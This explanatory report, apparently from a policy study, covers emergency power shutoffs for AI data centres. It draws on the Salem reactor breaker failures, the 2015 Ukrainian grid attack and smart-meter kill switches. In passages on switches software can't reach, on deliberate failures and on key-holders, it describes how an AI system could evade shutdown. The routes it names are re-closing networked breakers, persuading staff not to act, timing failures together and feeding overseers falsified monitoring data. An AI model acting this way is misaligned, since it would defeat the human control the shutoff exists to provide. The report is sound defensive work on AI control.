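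The equipment at the site must also verify who is ordering the shutoff. The control room could sign each order with a secret cryptographic key, and the receiver would check the signature before cutting the power. Each order would need a new serial number so that an intruder could not record and resend an old one. These checks would not stop someone whose access should have been revoked. At Folsom, the handprint scanner presumably identified the contractor correctly, but nobody had removed him from the list of people it let in. A control room would have to cancel an official's key as soon as that person lost the authority to use it. It could also require a second official's signature, though this would slow the order.

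Officials who cut the power remotely need instruments to confirm that the computers are off. The best evidence would come from current sensors on every rack feed, reporting over the shutoff's own link so that a system in control of the site's computers could not falsify the readings. If the racks have their own batteries, the feeds would show no current while the computers were still on, so officials would have to wait for the batteries to run down and then check for network traffic. A message that the breaker has received the command is not enough, because the breaker could still fail to open. The site's grid meter would not help either, as the Virginia events showed.

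The breakers then have to stay open. In *625.43*, an electricians' forum discussion about vehicle chargers, one member points out that a shunt trip opens a breaker but doesn't stop someone from switching it back on. Electricians solve this during repairs by padlocking the open breaker. For an AI shutoff, investigators could hold the keys. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring power before dealing with the threat would recreate the original problem, and recommends restarting in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. The lock should leave the cooling and fire detection running. An AI emergency gives no reason to stop the ventilation, which firefighters want off during a fire because it spreads smoke.

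### The case for a switch that software can't reach

An AI system with administrator rights could cancel a software shutdown or alter the settings of any UPS on the same network, but it can't change a pair of copper wires between a button and a breaker's trip coil. Gruetzemacher argues more generally that people don't have to outsmart such a system if their safeguards rely on physical limits it can't get around. He includes rapid physical shutdown under human control among these safeguards, though he is discussing energy infrastructure in general.

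The button's wiring would need to be separate from the building's network all the way to the breaker. Many modern breakers accept commands over that network, and an AI system that could send them could close the breaker and turn the power back on. The button would also fail if nobody pressed it. An AI system might persuade a guard not to, or an employee might refuse, which is the main reason for wanting a remote version.

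Adding a remote link brings back some of the software that the physical switch avoids, because a small computer has to receive the order and check its signature. Designers can limit the damage by keeping that receiver off the site's network and wiring it only to the trip coils, so that it can open the breakers but never close them. An attacker who took over the receiver could still cause an expensive outage, but could not turn an AI system back on. The local button should stay, wired directly to the breakers, in case the link fails. Similarly, the 2026 electrical code lets a remote control operate a building's main switch but not replace it, according to Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure*.

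## Two breakers in series that both failed: the Salem reactor, 1983

A shutoff command cannot cut the power if the breaker stays closed. Engineers guard against this by placing two or more breakers in series, one after another on the same supply line, so that opening any one of them stops the current. The Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey had two breakers in series on each of its two reactors. In February 1983, both breakers at Unit 1 failed to open on an automatic signal twice in four days.

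### Two failures in four days

A reactor's control rods stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. At Salem, electromagnets held the rods above the core, and the two breakers were in series on the line that supplied the magnets. If either breaker opened, the magnets would lose power and the rods would drop.

On 22 February Unit 1 was starting up, at 20 percent of full power, when it lost one of its electrical supplies. The water level in its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, fell quickly. The protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. The operators had seen the level falling and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. On 25 February the breakers failed again, at 12 percent power, and the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down.

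Neither failure damaged the plant. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes them as the first time an American commercial reactor had failed to scram (shut down in an emergency) on a valid automatic signal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* argues that the same fault at full power could have caused a very serious accident. The NRC's later risk analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, put the chance of damage to the reactor core at about 1 in 430 for each event, assuming that operators would fail to step in one time out of ten.

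### The latch inside each breaker

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The first, the undervoltage trip, had a coil that normally received 48 volts. When the protection system removed that voltage, a latch should have released a lever, which would lift the breaker's trip bar and open the breaker. The second, the shunt trip, opened the breaker when its coil received current at 125 volts. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage trips. The operators' manual switch acted on both devices, and the shunt trips opened the breakers. According to *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC staff's report on the case, the plant's safety analysis had not counted the shunt trip as a way to open the breakers.

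The latches in both undervoltage trips had stuck. The plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them and had no written procedure for it. In 1974, after a similar failure at another plant, the breakers' supplier, Westinghouse, had recommended cleaning and lightly lubricating the devices every six months. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) reprints that advice. Dircks concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. Dust, nicks in the latch and more frequent use than the designers intended probably contributed.

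On 6 January, one of Unit 2's breakers failed to open. PSE&G staff then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the undervoltage trips on Unit 1 as well, supervised by a Westinghouse representative, but they didn't follow the manufacturer's latest instructions. Their work orders described the breakers as unrelated to safety, so nobody from quality assurance reviewed the job. Both of Unit 1's breakers worked on 20 February and stuck two days later. They shared a design, a history of neglect and a recent repair, which a circuit diagram would not show. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent devices.

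The exact mechanism of the failure remains uncertain because PSE&G lubricated the failed devices before investigators could examine them, and nobody could then reproduce the fault. Westinghouse blamed maintenance and found nothing wrong with the design or manufacture. The NRC's consultant agreed about the maintenance but also found rough latch surfaces. Westinghouse had begun smoothing such surfaces by hand in 1973, after it made these devices.

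### Why nobody noticed the first failure

When two breakers are in series, a working breaker masks the failure of the other. When one of Unit 2's breakers stuck in January, the other opened and the reactor shut down. Single breakers had also failed at four other American plants, and federal regulators had issued warnings in 1971 and 1981. None of these failures stopped a reactor from shutting down, so they were easy to treat as minor maintenance problems.

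The operators' quick reaction hid the double failure of 22 February in the same way. According to PSE&G's account in the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), its investigation concentrated on why the operators had shut the reactor down manually. A computer had printed the sequence of events, including the automatic signal and the three-second gap, but the staff didn't examine the printout closely until 26 February, after the NRC asked questions. In its bulletin of 25 February, the NRC still treated it as unclear whether the automatic signal or the operators had opened the breakers on the 22nd. The NRC later fined PSE&G $850,000, its largest fine up to then, for starting the reactor with broken safety equipment.

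The control room also made it hard to recognise a failed shutdown. Dircks reports that it had more than a dozen different alarm sounds, and that the light marking the first alarm in a sequence looked pink and was hard to tell from the white ones. At least ten indicators on another panel appeared to have burnt-out bulbs.

An AI data centre could repeat the mistake of 22 February if a guard pressed the local button moments after a remote command failed. The power would go off, and people might assume the remote system had worked. Investigators would need to compare the time of each command with the time each breaker opened, and count any breaker that stayed closed as a failure, even if another had cut the power.

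### What the NRC ordered

The NRC set up a task force to study what the failures meant for other plants. Its report, NUREG-1000, led to the orders that *Issue 75* summarises. In July 1983, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) required plant owners to establish the cause of every unscheduled shutdown before restarting. They also had to identify safety equipment correctly in work orders, keep the manufacturers' instructions up to date, and test equipment after repairing it. Plants with breakers like Salem's had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well as the undervoltage trip, and test each separately.

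PSE&G fitted new undervoltage trips at Salem. The manufacturer had tested each one 25 times, and PSE&G tested them ten more times after installation. Every six months, staff were to measure the force needed to lift each breaker's trip bar, and the undervoltage trip had to deliver at least twice that force. Whenever the panels showed that the protection system had signaled a shutdown, operators were told to shut the reactor down by hand as well, without waiting to see whether the breakers opened.

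After Salem, the NRC requested tests of breakers at other plants, and its *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983) reports the results. No breakers of the same type as Salem's failed, although seven of the 28 plants with that type had not followed Westinghouse's maintenance advice. Some breakers of other types failed or opened very slowly. One type that should have opened in less than a tenth of a second sometimes took about 25 seconds.

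### The arithmetic of fail-safes in series

Suppose a cut-off fails to open on one command in a thousand, so its failure probability p is 0.001. If failures are independent, n cut-offs in series all fail with probability pⁿ. Two would fail together once in a million commands, and three once in a billion.

To allow for common causes, engineers often assume that a fraction β of each device's failures come from a cause that disables its partner too. The probability that both fail is then about

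βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that both devices fail separately at the same time. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as two independent devices would. A third identical device adds almost no protection, because the same cause would usually disable it too.

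The NRC's risk analysis of Salem used a larger shared fraction. It gave the first breaker a normal failure probability of 0.0015, and the second a probability of 0.19 if the first had already failed. At those rates, both breakers would fail about once in 3,500 commands, compared with about once in 440,000 if their failures were independent.

Any one of the cut-offs can stop the power by mistake, so the rate of spurious trips rises in proportion to the number of devices. The figures in this table are based on an assumed rate of one spurious trip per device every 50 years.

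| Identical cut-offs in series | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 | 25 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 | 17 years |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | About 1 in 10,000 | 12.5 years |

### Requiring more than one device to agree

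Salem's breakers formed a one-of-two arrangement, in which opening either breaker cuts the power. Designers who worry more about spurious trips can use a two-of-two arrangement, such as two breakers in parallel, in which current flows until both have opened.

A two-of-three arrangement cuts the power when any two of three devices act. One way to build it is with three parallel branches, each with two switches in series: A and B, B and C, and A and C. If only A opens, current still flows through the branch with B and C. If A and B both open, every branch is broken.

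If failures are independent, the arrangements compare as follows for a device that misses one command in a thousand and has a 2 percent chance (q) of tripping by mistake each year.

| Arrangement | Missed shutoffs per command | Spurious shutoffs per year |
|---|---|---|
| One device | p = 1 in 1,000 | q = 200 in 10,000 |
| One-of-two | p² = 1 in 1 million | 2q = 400 in 10,000 |
| Two-of-two | 2p = 1 in 500 | q² = 4 in 10,000 |
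| Two-of-three | 3p² = 3 in 1 million | 3q² = 12 in 10,000 |

The spurious-shutoff figures for two-of-two and two-of-three err on the high side, since staff would usually repair one falsely tripped device before another tripped. If a tenth of failures are shared, one-of-two and two-of-three both fail on about 1 command in 10,000. Two-of-three then protects almost as well as one-of-two and causes far fewer spurious shutoffs, which makes it attractive for a 500 MW AI site that would lose $14 million or more for each day without power.

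Breakers that size are expensive, so a designer might have three small receivers vote on whether a command is genuine and then send the result to two large breakers in series. The circuit that counts the votes would be a single point of failure unless the designer duplicated it too. Requiring two officials to approve an order is a two-of-two arrangement, which prevents most mistaken orders but also blocks a valid order if either official is unreachable or refuses.

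### How often to test

A breaker with a stuck latch can stay closed for months without anyone knowing. If such faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that a breaker has one t hours after its last test is about λt. It rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, T hours later, so on average

average failure probability ≈ λT/2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one fault in about 57 years, a breaker tested yearly (every 8,760 hours) has an average failure probability of 0.0088, or about 1 in 114. Testing it quarterly, every 2,190 hours, lowers this to 0.0022, or about 1 in 457.

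Frequent testing helps two independent breakers more than it helps one. If they are tested at the same time, both are most likely to be in a failed state just before the next test, and the average probability that both have failed is (λT)²/3, where λ is each breaker's failure rate and T is the time between tests. Moving from yearly to quarterly tests cuts that probability from about 1 in 9,800 to 1 in 156,000. But the probability of a shared fault, which disables both breakers, falls only in proportion to the interval. If a tenth of faults are shared, the same change cuts the probability that both have failed from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,500.

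Testing the breakers alternately can help find faults they share. Before the failures, Salem's staff tested one breaker each month, so each was tested every two months. Staff would usually discover a fault affecting both at the next monthly test, provided that they checked the second breaker immediately after finding the first one stuck.

Estimates of how often to test the breakers varied widely with the assumptions used. In an NRC memo, *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, Houston (1983) calculated the test interval that would keep the probability of a failed automatic shutdown to 3 in 100,000. Treating the two breakers as one system that had failed once in 250 reactor-years gave six days. Treating them as independent, with 21 recorded single-breaker failures in 220 reactor-years, gave 35 days but left out failures with a common cause. Westinghouse's own failure data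 gave 2.5 years. Houston warned that both models might be greatly oversimplified and recommended testing every 30 days.

These formulas also assume that a test finds every fault and that a breaker that passes will keep working until a new fault develops. Salem's breakers passed a real test on 20 February and failed on the 22nd. After the Salem failures, a breaker at Arkansas Nuclear One passed its test and stuck a few days later. Measuring how long a breaker takes to open gives more warning than a pass-or-fail result, because a sticky mechanism may slow down before it jams.

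Testing also has drawbacks. Each test wears the mechanism. To test a breaker without shutting the reactor down, Salem's staff closed a bypass breaker that carried current around it. During the test, the bypass breaker and the remaining trip breaker both took their signals from one set of logic circuits, so a single fault there could block an automatic shutdown. Staff might also forget to restore the normal connections. Houston thought that PSE&G's plan to test the shunt trips every week might do more harm than good.

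An AI data centre would have the same difficulty, since a full test of its shutoff stops the computers. Because NVIDIA's standard racks have a spare supply cable, staff could test the cables' breakers one at a time without interrupting the computers. That wouldn't show whether one command from a distant control room opens all the breakers. The operator could test the whole chain one hall at a time, perhaps when each hall is already due to shut down for maintenance.

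### Opening on loss of signal or on command

Salem's undervoltage trip opened the breaker when its signal disappeared, and the shunt trip opened it when a signal arrived. A fault that cuts off the signal, such as a broken wire, can therefore trigger the undervoltage trip but disable the shunt trip.

| Fault | Device that opens on loss of signal | Device that opens on command |
|---|---|---|
| Cut signal wire or dead control battery | Spurious trip | Missed shutoff |
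| Burnt-out coil | Spurious trip | Missed shutoff |
| Stray voltage on the signal wire | Missed shutoff | Spurious trip |
| Jammed mechanism | Missed shutoff | Missed shutoff |

Only the undervoltage trip was fail-safe, because it would open the breaker if the plant lost control power. Yet its latch jammed at Salem, and the shunt trip, which needed power but had a reliable battery to supply it, opened the breakers both times. More than 70 percent of the known failures of these reactor breakers came from the undervoltage trip. Houston adds that its coil carried current constantly and therefore ran warm, which may have made it fail more often, and that its latch was more complicated than the shunt trip's mechanism.

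Fitting both devices protects against most of the faults in the table, because few would disable both at once. Using different devices lowers β in the formula for shared failures. If two identical cut-offs share a tenth of their failures and two different ones share a hundredth, the identical pair fails about once in 10,000 commands and the different pair about once in 91,000. Adding a third identical device would improve reliability much less.

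Using different kinds of shutdown device offers limited protection when the same people maintain them all. In 1983 W. Kerr, a member of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, pointed out that the task force had blamed Salem's failure on poor maintenance and poor management, and asked how adding a different kind of shutdown device would address that problem. A crew that neglects one device may well neglect the other, and two different trip devices still depend on the breaker they share.

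Later experience partly addresses his point. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) reviewed breaker failures from 1986 to early 1991. In several cases one trip device failed but the other didn't, and only one breaker stayed closed because both had failed. Another breaker failed to open fully during a test soon after the review. Plants had also improved their maintenance and testing in the same period, so this record can't be credited to the second device alone. The agency judged the changes good enough to drop its plan for tests of how long the breakers last.

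### Chip, rack, building and grid

Someone could cut power to an AI data centre at the grid connection, the building, the rack or the chip. If the site has backup power, cutting the grid connection alone may not shut it down, so these are not four fail-safes in series. Four such fail-safes would all fail together only once in a trillion commands if each independently missed one command in a thousand.

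Either of two breakers in series can cut the power, but only on the supply path they share. Where generators and batteries feed the racks through paths that join below the grid breaker, they can keep the racks powered after it opens, so that breaker doesn't count as a fail-safe for stopping the computers.

Opening the grid breaker would be useful if the generators were cut off as well, but then both cuts have to work. The chance that at least one fails is about 2p, or 1 in 500, and even if both work, the computers would run for a few minutes on their batteries. A breaker between the UPS and the racks is better, but designers still have to check for supplies that go around it, such as rack batteries or the bypass that feeds the racks during repairs in many UPS installations.

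The four supply cables of an NVIDIA rack are parallel paths too. One alone might still power some of the servers, so a shutoff should open the breakers on all four. The chance that at least one of those breakers sticks is about 1 in 250.

A larger site has more breakers, so it is more likely that at least one will fail. Meta's 150 MW data centre has sixty main switchboards. If each had one shutoff breaker with a 0.001 probability of failing to open, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6 percent. One switchboard supplies about 1,400 processors, which is far too few to train the largest models quickly but more than enough to run a finished one. If a tenth of breaker failures affected both breakers in a pair, adding a second breaker in series at each switchboard would reduce the chance that any switchboard stayed connected to 0.6 percent. It would also add sixty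 breakers to maintain and double the number of spurious trips.

If the sixty breakers came from one manufacturer and one crew maintained them, a shared fault could stop many of them from opening, and much of the site would keep running. Cut-offs at different levels can also fail from a shared cause that a wiring diagram doesn't show. For example, the rack breakers and the processors' power controls might take commands from the same management servers, or the trip coils in two sets of breakers might depend on the same control battery.

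The Salem failure is a reason to use a different kind of device at each level. For instance, the breakers for a building could open when they lose a signal, and those for each rack could open on command. The two levels could also have different suppliers, maintenance crews and communication links. Chips that stop when their permission to run expires would add a cut-off with no moving parts. Salem is also a reason to keep the local button, because the operators' switch there worked through a device that the automatic signal didn't use.

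### Failures that someone chooses

All these calculations treat failures as accidents. Dust and dry latches caused the failures at Salem, with no connection to when the breakers would be needed, and engineers can estimate p and β from records of past accidents. An AI system able to interfere with its own shutoff, or a person helping it, could time separate failures to coincide, as the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 did with a power company's equipment.

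Multiplying small failure probabilities gives false confidence against such an opponent. Protection depends on whether the opponent can disable every cut-off before someone uses one. Two breakers with excellent test records and entirely separate mechanisms would offer little protection if someone with access to one system could disable both.

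## Attackers who opened the breakers: the Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the remote controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) calls it the first publicly acknowledged power outage resulting from a cyberattack. A remote shutoff for AI sites would use similar equipment, so attackers who took it over could cut power to sites that were working properly or block a genuine shutoff order.

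### What the attackers controlled

The three companies run regional distribution networks, which carry electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. Their staff could open and close breakers at many substations from a control room. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* that the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. Several attackers operated the breakers remotely, and the companies believed the attackers had obtained genuine login details beforehand. The breakers therefore worked normally and responded to valid commands. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the companies' workers watched helplessly as the substations went down.

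One company, Kyivoblenergo, told its customers that it had lost 30 substations, starting at about 3:35 p.m. The most detailed public analysis is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's centre for sharing information on threats, and SANS, a security training company. It counts at least 27 lost substations across all three companies and says the true number is probably higher.

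The attackers also locked staff out of their workstations and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff could not have closed the breakers from the control room even if they had recovered their computers. In at least one company, the attackers had also scheduled a shutdown of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) so that the blackout would hit the company's computers. Thousands of fake calls kept customers from reaching one call centre.

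A government trying to stop an AI system would need to cut the power to a data centre in much the same way. The attackers in Ukraine had prepared for at least six months, but someone who took over a ready-made shutoff would not have to build their own.

CISA's investigators relied on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations and could not examine the technical evidence themselves. E-ISAC and SANS had more evidence, including samples of the attackers' software, and rated the attack as confirmed. In 2021 the US government attributed it to Russian state hackers.

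### Why crews could restore the power

The companies sent crews to the substations to switch the equipment to manual and close the breakers by hand, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. One company had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 p.m. E&E News reports that the crews restored power within six hours, using Soviet-era manual controls. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. Two months later, though, the three companies were still running their networks with restrictions.

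The crews needed breakers that worked without the network, and they had to know where those breakers were. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual operation is easier for a company in one small region than for one whose equipment is scattered across several states.

Without manual controls, the companies would have had to replace the damaged communication devices before they could close any breakers. E-ISAC and SANS advise companies to consider how many spares they would need. A data centre is compact and usually has staff on site, so it would be easier to restore by hand than a regional network. But if attackers triggered an AI site's shutoff and then destroyed the equipment that releases the lock on its breakers, the site would stay off until someone replaced that equipment or removed the lock. At the earlier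 estimate of $14 million to $16 million a day for a 500 MW site, a six-hour outage would cost about $4 million, and a two-week wait for a part would cost about $200 million.

Some American experts concluded that the most important parts of the grid should have controls with no software in them. Michael Assante, one of the analysts who wrote the E-ISAC and SANS report, had argued for this together with two colleagues. Senator Risch, who sponsored a bill to study such "retro" controls, said that the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology. Fairley reports in *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* that both houses of Congress later passed versions of the idea. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called it "a step backward" to pursue manual control at the expense of better software defences. An AI shutoff can have both a wired local button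 and a well-protected remote link.

### Anderson and Fuloria on remote off switches

Five years before the blackout, Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, computer scientists at Cambridge, warned in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010) about smart meters, which would let electricity companies cut off any home remotely. British energy companies wanted this ability so that they could move non-paying customers to prepayment without going to court, according to a post of the same name on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2010). The British plan covered 47 million meters, and the government intended to route their communications through one central hub.

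One such switch can only inconvenience one household, but Anderson and Fuloria warned that whoever controlled the hub could send the same command to every meter. An attacker who also changed the meters' cryptographic keys would lock the companies out, and electricians would have to wire around the meters house by house. Some homes would have no power for weeks, and replacing the meters would take years. A software error could do the same damage, because no company could quickly repair 8 million meters.

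The companion paper *On the security economics of electricity metering* contrasts a utility's wish to disable any meter remotely, to reduce theft, with a prudent state's reasons to worry about that ability. The utility would benefit from a remote switch every day, while the whole country would bear the risk of an attack.

They discuss four main remedies.

They borrowed the idea of shared control from nuclear weapons, which can be used only by certain combinations of officers acting together. Each meter could hold the keys of all six big British suppliers, so that if hackers took over one supplier, another could take on its customers and turn their power back on. But then anyone who stole one key could take over every meter in the country. They therefore suggest requiring agreement between two or more companies, or between one company and the regulator.

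The manufacturer would build a second, backup key into each meter and keep the matching secret offline, perhaps in a bank vault that the regulator could open only by applying to a court. If someone stole the main key, the backup could cancel it. The backup would help less if the attacker had taken a job at the energy company, because he might keep his access after the keys changed.

The regulator's equipment could normally limit transfers of control to a few thousand meters a day. At 5,000 a day, an attacker would need almost 26 years to take over 47 million meters. But at the same rate, rescuing the 4 million customers of one hacked supplier would take 800 days. Someone would therefore need the authority to lift the limit, and attackers would then want that authority too.

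Many prepayment meters have a local override, a button that releases about 20 kilowatt-hours after the credit runs out, enough to supply a typical British home for about two days. Anderson and Fuloria reject giving everyone an unlimited "on" button, because criminals could use it to avoid paying.

They also advise against using the off switch for ordinary shortages. A company could instead raise a customer's price from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours and let the customer decide what to turn off. The same reasoning would keep routine curtailment of data centres separate from an AI shutoff. Grid staff who reduce a site's load several times a summer would then not need the emergency command, so fewer people could lose or misuse it.

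These remedies leave open who should hold the key that can replace all the others. Anderson and Fuloria consider the regulator and the meter manufacturers, but doubt that either would want to hold it if that came with legal liability.

### The inverters that stopped in 2024

A manufacturer can also hold a switch that its customers don't know about. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes use. According to *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German technology blog BornCity, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in several countries from 15 November 2024. Their screens displayed a message that they were not permitted there. A commercial dispute was apparently behind this. An American company, Sol-Ark, had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States, but other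 sellers had imported them anyway.

BornCity concludes that Deye switched the inverters off over the internet. Deye denied this to heise online, a German technology news site. Deye said that the inverters regularly check their own authorisation, and that a few, all in the United States, had failed the check and displayed a message without anyone intervening. Sol-Ark said it had no control over what Deye did. Inverters without an internet connection reportedly kept working, but this doesn't show which account is right, because an automatic check might also need a connection.

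For the owners, the result was the same either way. One reader of the blog wrote that his house in Costa Rica had no power or water for 16 days, until Deye gave him a code. This is a single unverified comment, but it suggests that an automatic check can cut off someone far from the dispute behind it, and that restoring power can take a long time when only one company can do it.

Attackers could also take control of a manufacturer's switch. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, describes flaws in the online platforms that Deye and Solarman use to manage solar plants. The affected equipment had a capacity of about 195 GW, a fifth of the world's solar power. Christoph Podewils, who heads a trade group of European solar manufacturers, told DW in May 2026, "All inverter companies, they do have something like a kill switch". He thinks control of about 10 GW would be enough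 to seriously disrupt Europe's grid. His group's members compete with Chinese companies. According to DW, nobody is known to have shut down part of a European grid this way.

Governments have nevertheless started to act on the risk. In May 2026 the European Commission stopped EU funds from paying for Chinese inverters. On 28 July the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), put foreign-made inverters on a list of equipment that generally can't receive new approvals. The security review behind the decision warned that foreign companies could turn inverters off remotely, according to Fox Business' *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*. The FCC soon narrowed the rule substantially, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *FCC substantially revises Covered List restrictions on foreign-produced power inverters*.

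### Four dangers of a single point of control

If one person, key or system can trigger or block an AI shutoff alone, it can go wrong in four ways.

Attackers can steal the command to cut power, as they did in Ukraine, or its lawful holder can abuse it. Anderson and Fuloria imagined a government blacking out families who missed an energy-saving target, and a minister could similarly threaten to shut down an AI company to win a concession. The holder or a faulty software update can also send the command by accident. Finally, someone can block the command when it is needed. The damage that kept Ukrainian staff from closing their breakers would also have kept them from opening any. The command would also go unsent if its only key-holder were asleep, bribed or persuaded that there was no emergency.

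Theft, abuse or accident can cause a remote cutoff to turn off computers that should be running, and the cutoff can also be blocked when it is needed. Most safeguards against one of these failures make the other more likely.

| Safeguard | Against theft, abuse and accident | Against blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Several holders must agree | One stolen key or one mistake is not enough | Helps if there are spare holders; hurts if all must agree |
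| Backup key | Officials can cancel a stolen key | Helps if the main key is lost |
| Rate limit | Limits how many sites go off before someone notices | Slows a lawful order to stop many sites |
| Local override | Staff can end a false shutoff | Staff can undo a lawful one |

The line between theft and abuse can be thin when someone keeps access that he should have lost, like the contractor in California.

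### Whether a mandated shutoff would be a target

Opponents of a shutoff law argue that the switch would be more dangerous than the AI it was meant to stop. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner in July 2026, attacks a bill in the US Congress. The article describes a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, and objects that such science fiction makes bad policy.

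The title's claim is easiest to defend if the law created a single shutdown command for the whole country. A hostile state could use it during a crisis to stop a large share of the country's computing at once, and the sudden loss of demand could also disturb the grid. An AI system might use the command against the computers that people were using to defend themselves. The command would become a more valuable target as hospitals, banks and armed forces grew more dependent on AI.

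Supporters reply that no law had required an emergency shutoff in Ukraine and that the companies had installed remote controls for convenience. They add that many data centres already have breakers and UPS systems that accept commands over a network, so a law would add a serious new target mainly if it connected sites that are now separate. Anderson and Fuloria similarly suggest that eighteen different combinations of supplier and meter might limit how far an attack could spread.

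Britain's plan involved 47 million meters, whereas Epoch AI's list of large AI data centres has 99 entries. With so few sites, each could have its own keys and receiver, and technicians could visit all of them in days or weeks if the keys had to change. A false shutoff at an AI site could be expensive, but it wouldn't turn off the heating in people's homes.

These replies seem convincing for a system in which each order names one site and the site checks it separately, but they are much weaker for a national button. They also depend on good security at the control room. CISA advises industrial companies to plan for a safe shutdown on the assumption that their own control system is working against them, and that advice is worth copying there.

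### Three key-holders out of five

Shared control can reduce both the risk of theft and the risk of blocking if there are more key holders than the rule requires. Suppose five people each hold a key to the shutoff, and any three can trigger it. Each holder has a 90% chance of being reachable in time and a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker has stolen the key or the holder is willing to misuse it.

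If the holders are independent, the chance of reaching at least three is the sum of the chances of reaching exactly three, exactly four and all five:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. Replacing 0.9 with 0.01 and 0.1 with 0.99 gives the chance that at least three are compromised, about 1 in 100,000. A single holder would be reachable 90 percent of the time and compromised 1 time in 100, so the group does better on both counts.

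| Rule | Enough holders reachable in time | Enough holders compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One holder only | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 1 in 20 |
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any four of five | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| All five | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

On these figures, requiring three of five holders to sign is a reasonable compromise. Requiring all five would prevent almost every theft, but about four in ten orders would fail because a holder was missing. A compromised holder might also refuse to sign a genuine order. Counting such holders as unreachable lowers the chance that a genuine order succeeds under three of five from 99.1 to 98.9 percent.

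The 0.9 figure depends on how much time the holders have to answer. If they had only a few minutes and each answered 60 percent of the time, the chance that at least three of the five would answer would fall to 68 percent. If only two signatures were required, the chance of getting them would be 91 percent. A government that wanted to cut power within minutes would therefore need to staff the holders' desks around the clock, or require fewer signatures and accept a greater risk of misuse.

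### When the holders are not independent

Real key-holders share telephone networks, equipment suppliers and sources of information, so a single cause can affect several of them at once, as happened to the two breakers at Salem. Such common causes worsen the figure for misuse much more than the figure for reachability.

Suppose each holder is still unreachable 10 percent of the time, but a tenth of those absences come from one event, such as a failed telephone network, that cuts off all five at once. The chance of reaching three falls from 99.1 to 98.4 percent, so failures roughly double.

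Suppose that a tenth of compromises are shared in the same way, perhaps because all five holders use the same model of signing device and it has a flaw. The probability that all five are compromised together is then 0.001. The chance of misuse rises a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, which is only ten times better than with a single holder. Requiring four or five signatures hardly helps, because a shared compromise gives the attacker all five. If only a hundredth of compromises are shared, the chance of misuse is still about 1 in 9,000.

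The obvious remedy is to choose holders from different institutions, such as the energy regulator, the grid operator, a court and an AI safety agency, and to give them devices from different manufacturers. AI companies are a doubtful choice, since they might gain from a rival's shutdown and would resist their own. Anderson and Fuloria similarly thought that energy companies would stall if asked to approve a new competitor.

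Holders from different institutions could still make the same mistake if all five relied on one monitoring system. An attacker who falsified its reports could get three honest holders to sign a wrongful order, and an AI system trying to avoid a shutoff could send all five reassuring data. At least some of the holders would need their own source of information, such as an inspector at the site.

In an AI shutoff system, the receiver at each site should also count the signatures itself, so that an attacker who took over the control room would still have to obtain three keys. The Ukrainian attackers worked from the companies' own control systems. A rule that three managers must approve each command would not have stopped them if the breakers had accepted any command from those systems.

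### Rate limits and local override at an AI site

A rate limit for AI shutoffs could let three key-holders cut off one site an hour but require four signatures for anything faster. A thief with three keys would need about four days to shut down all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list, and the other holders would probably cancel the keys after the first few shutoffs. A lawful order to stop every site at once would need four holders, who would be reachable 91.9 percent of the time. Grid operators would also want large cuts spread out, but over minutes rather than days.

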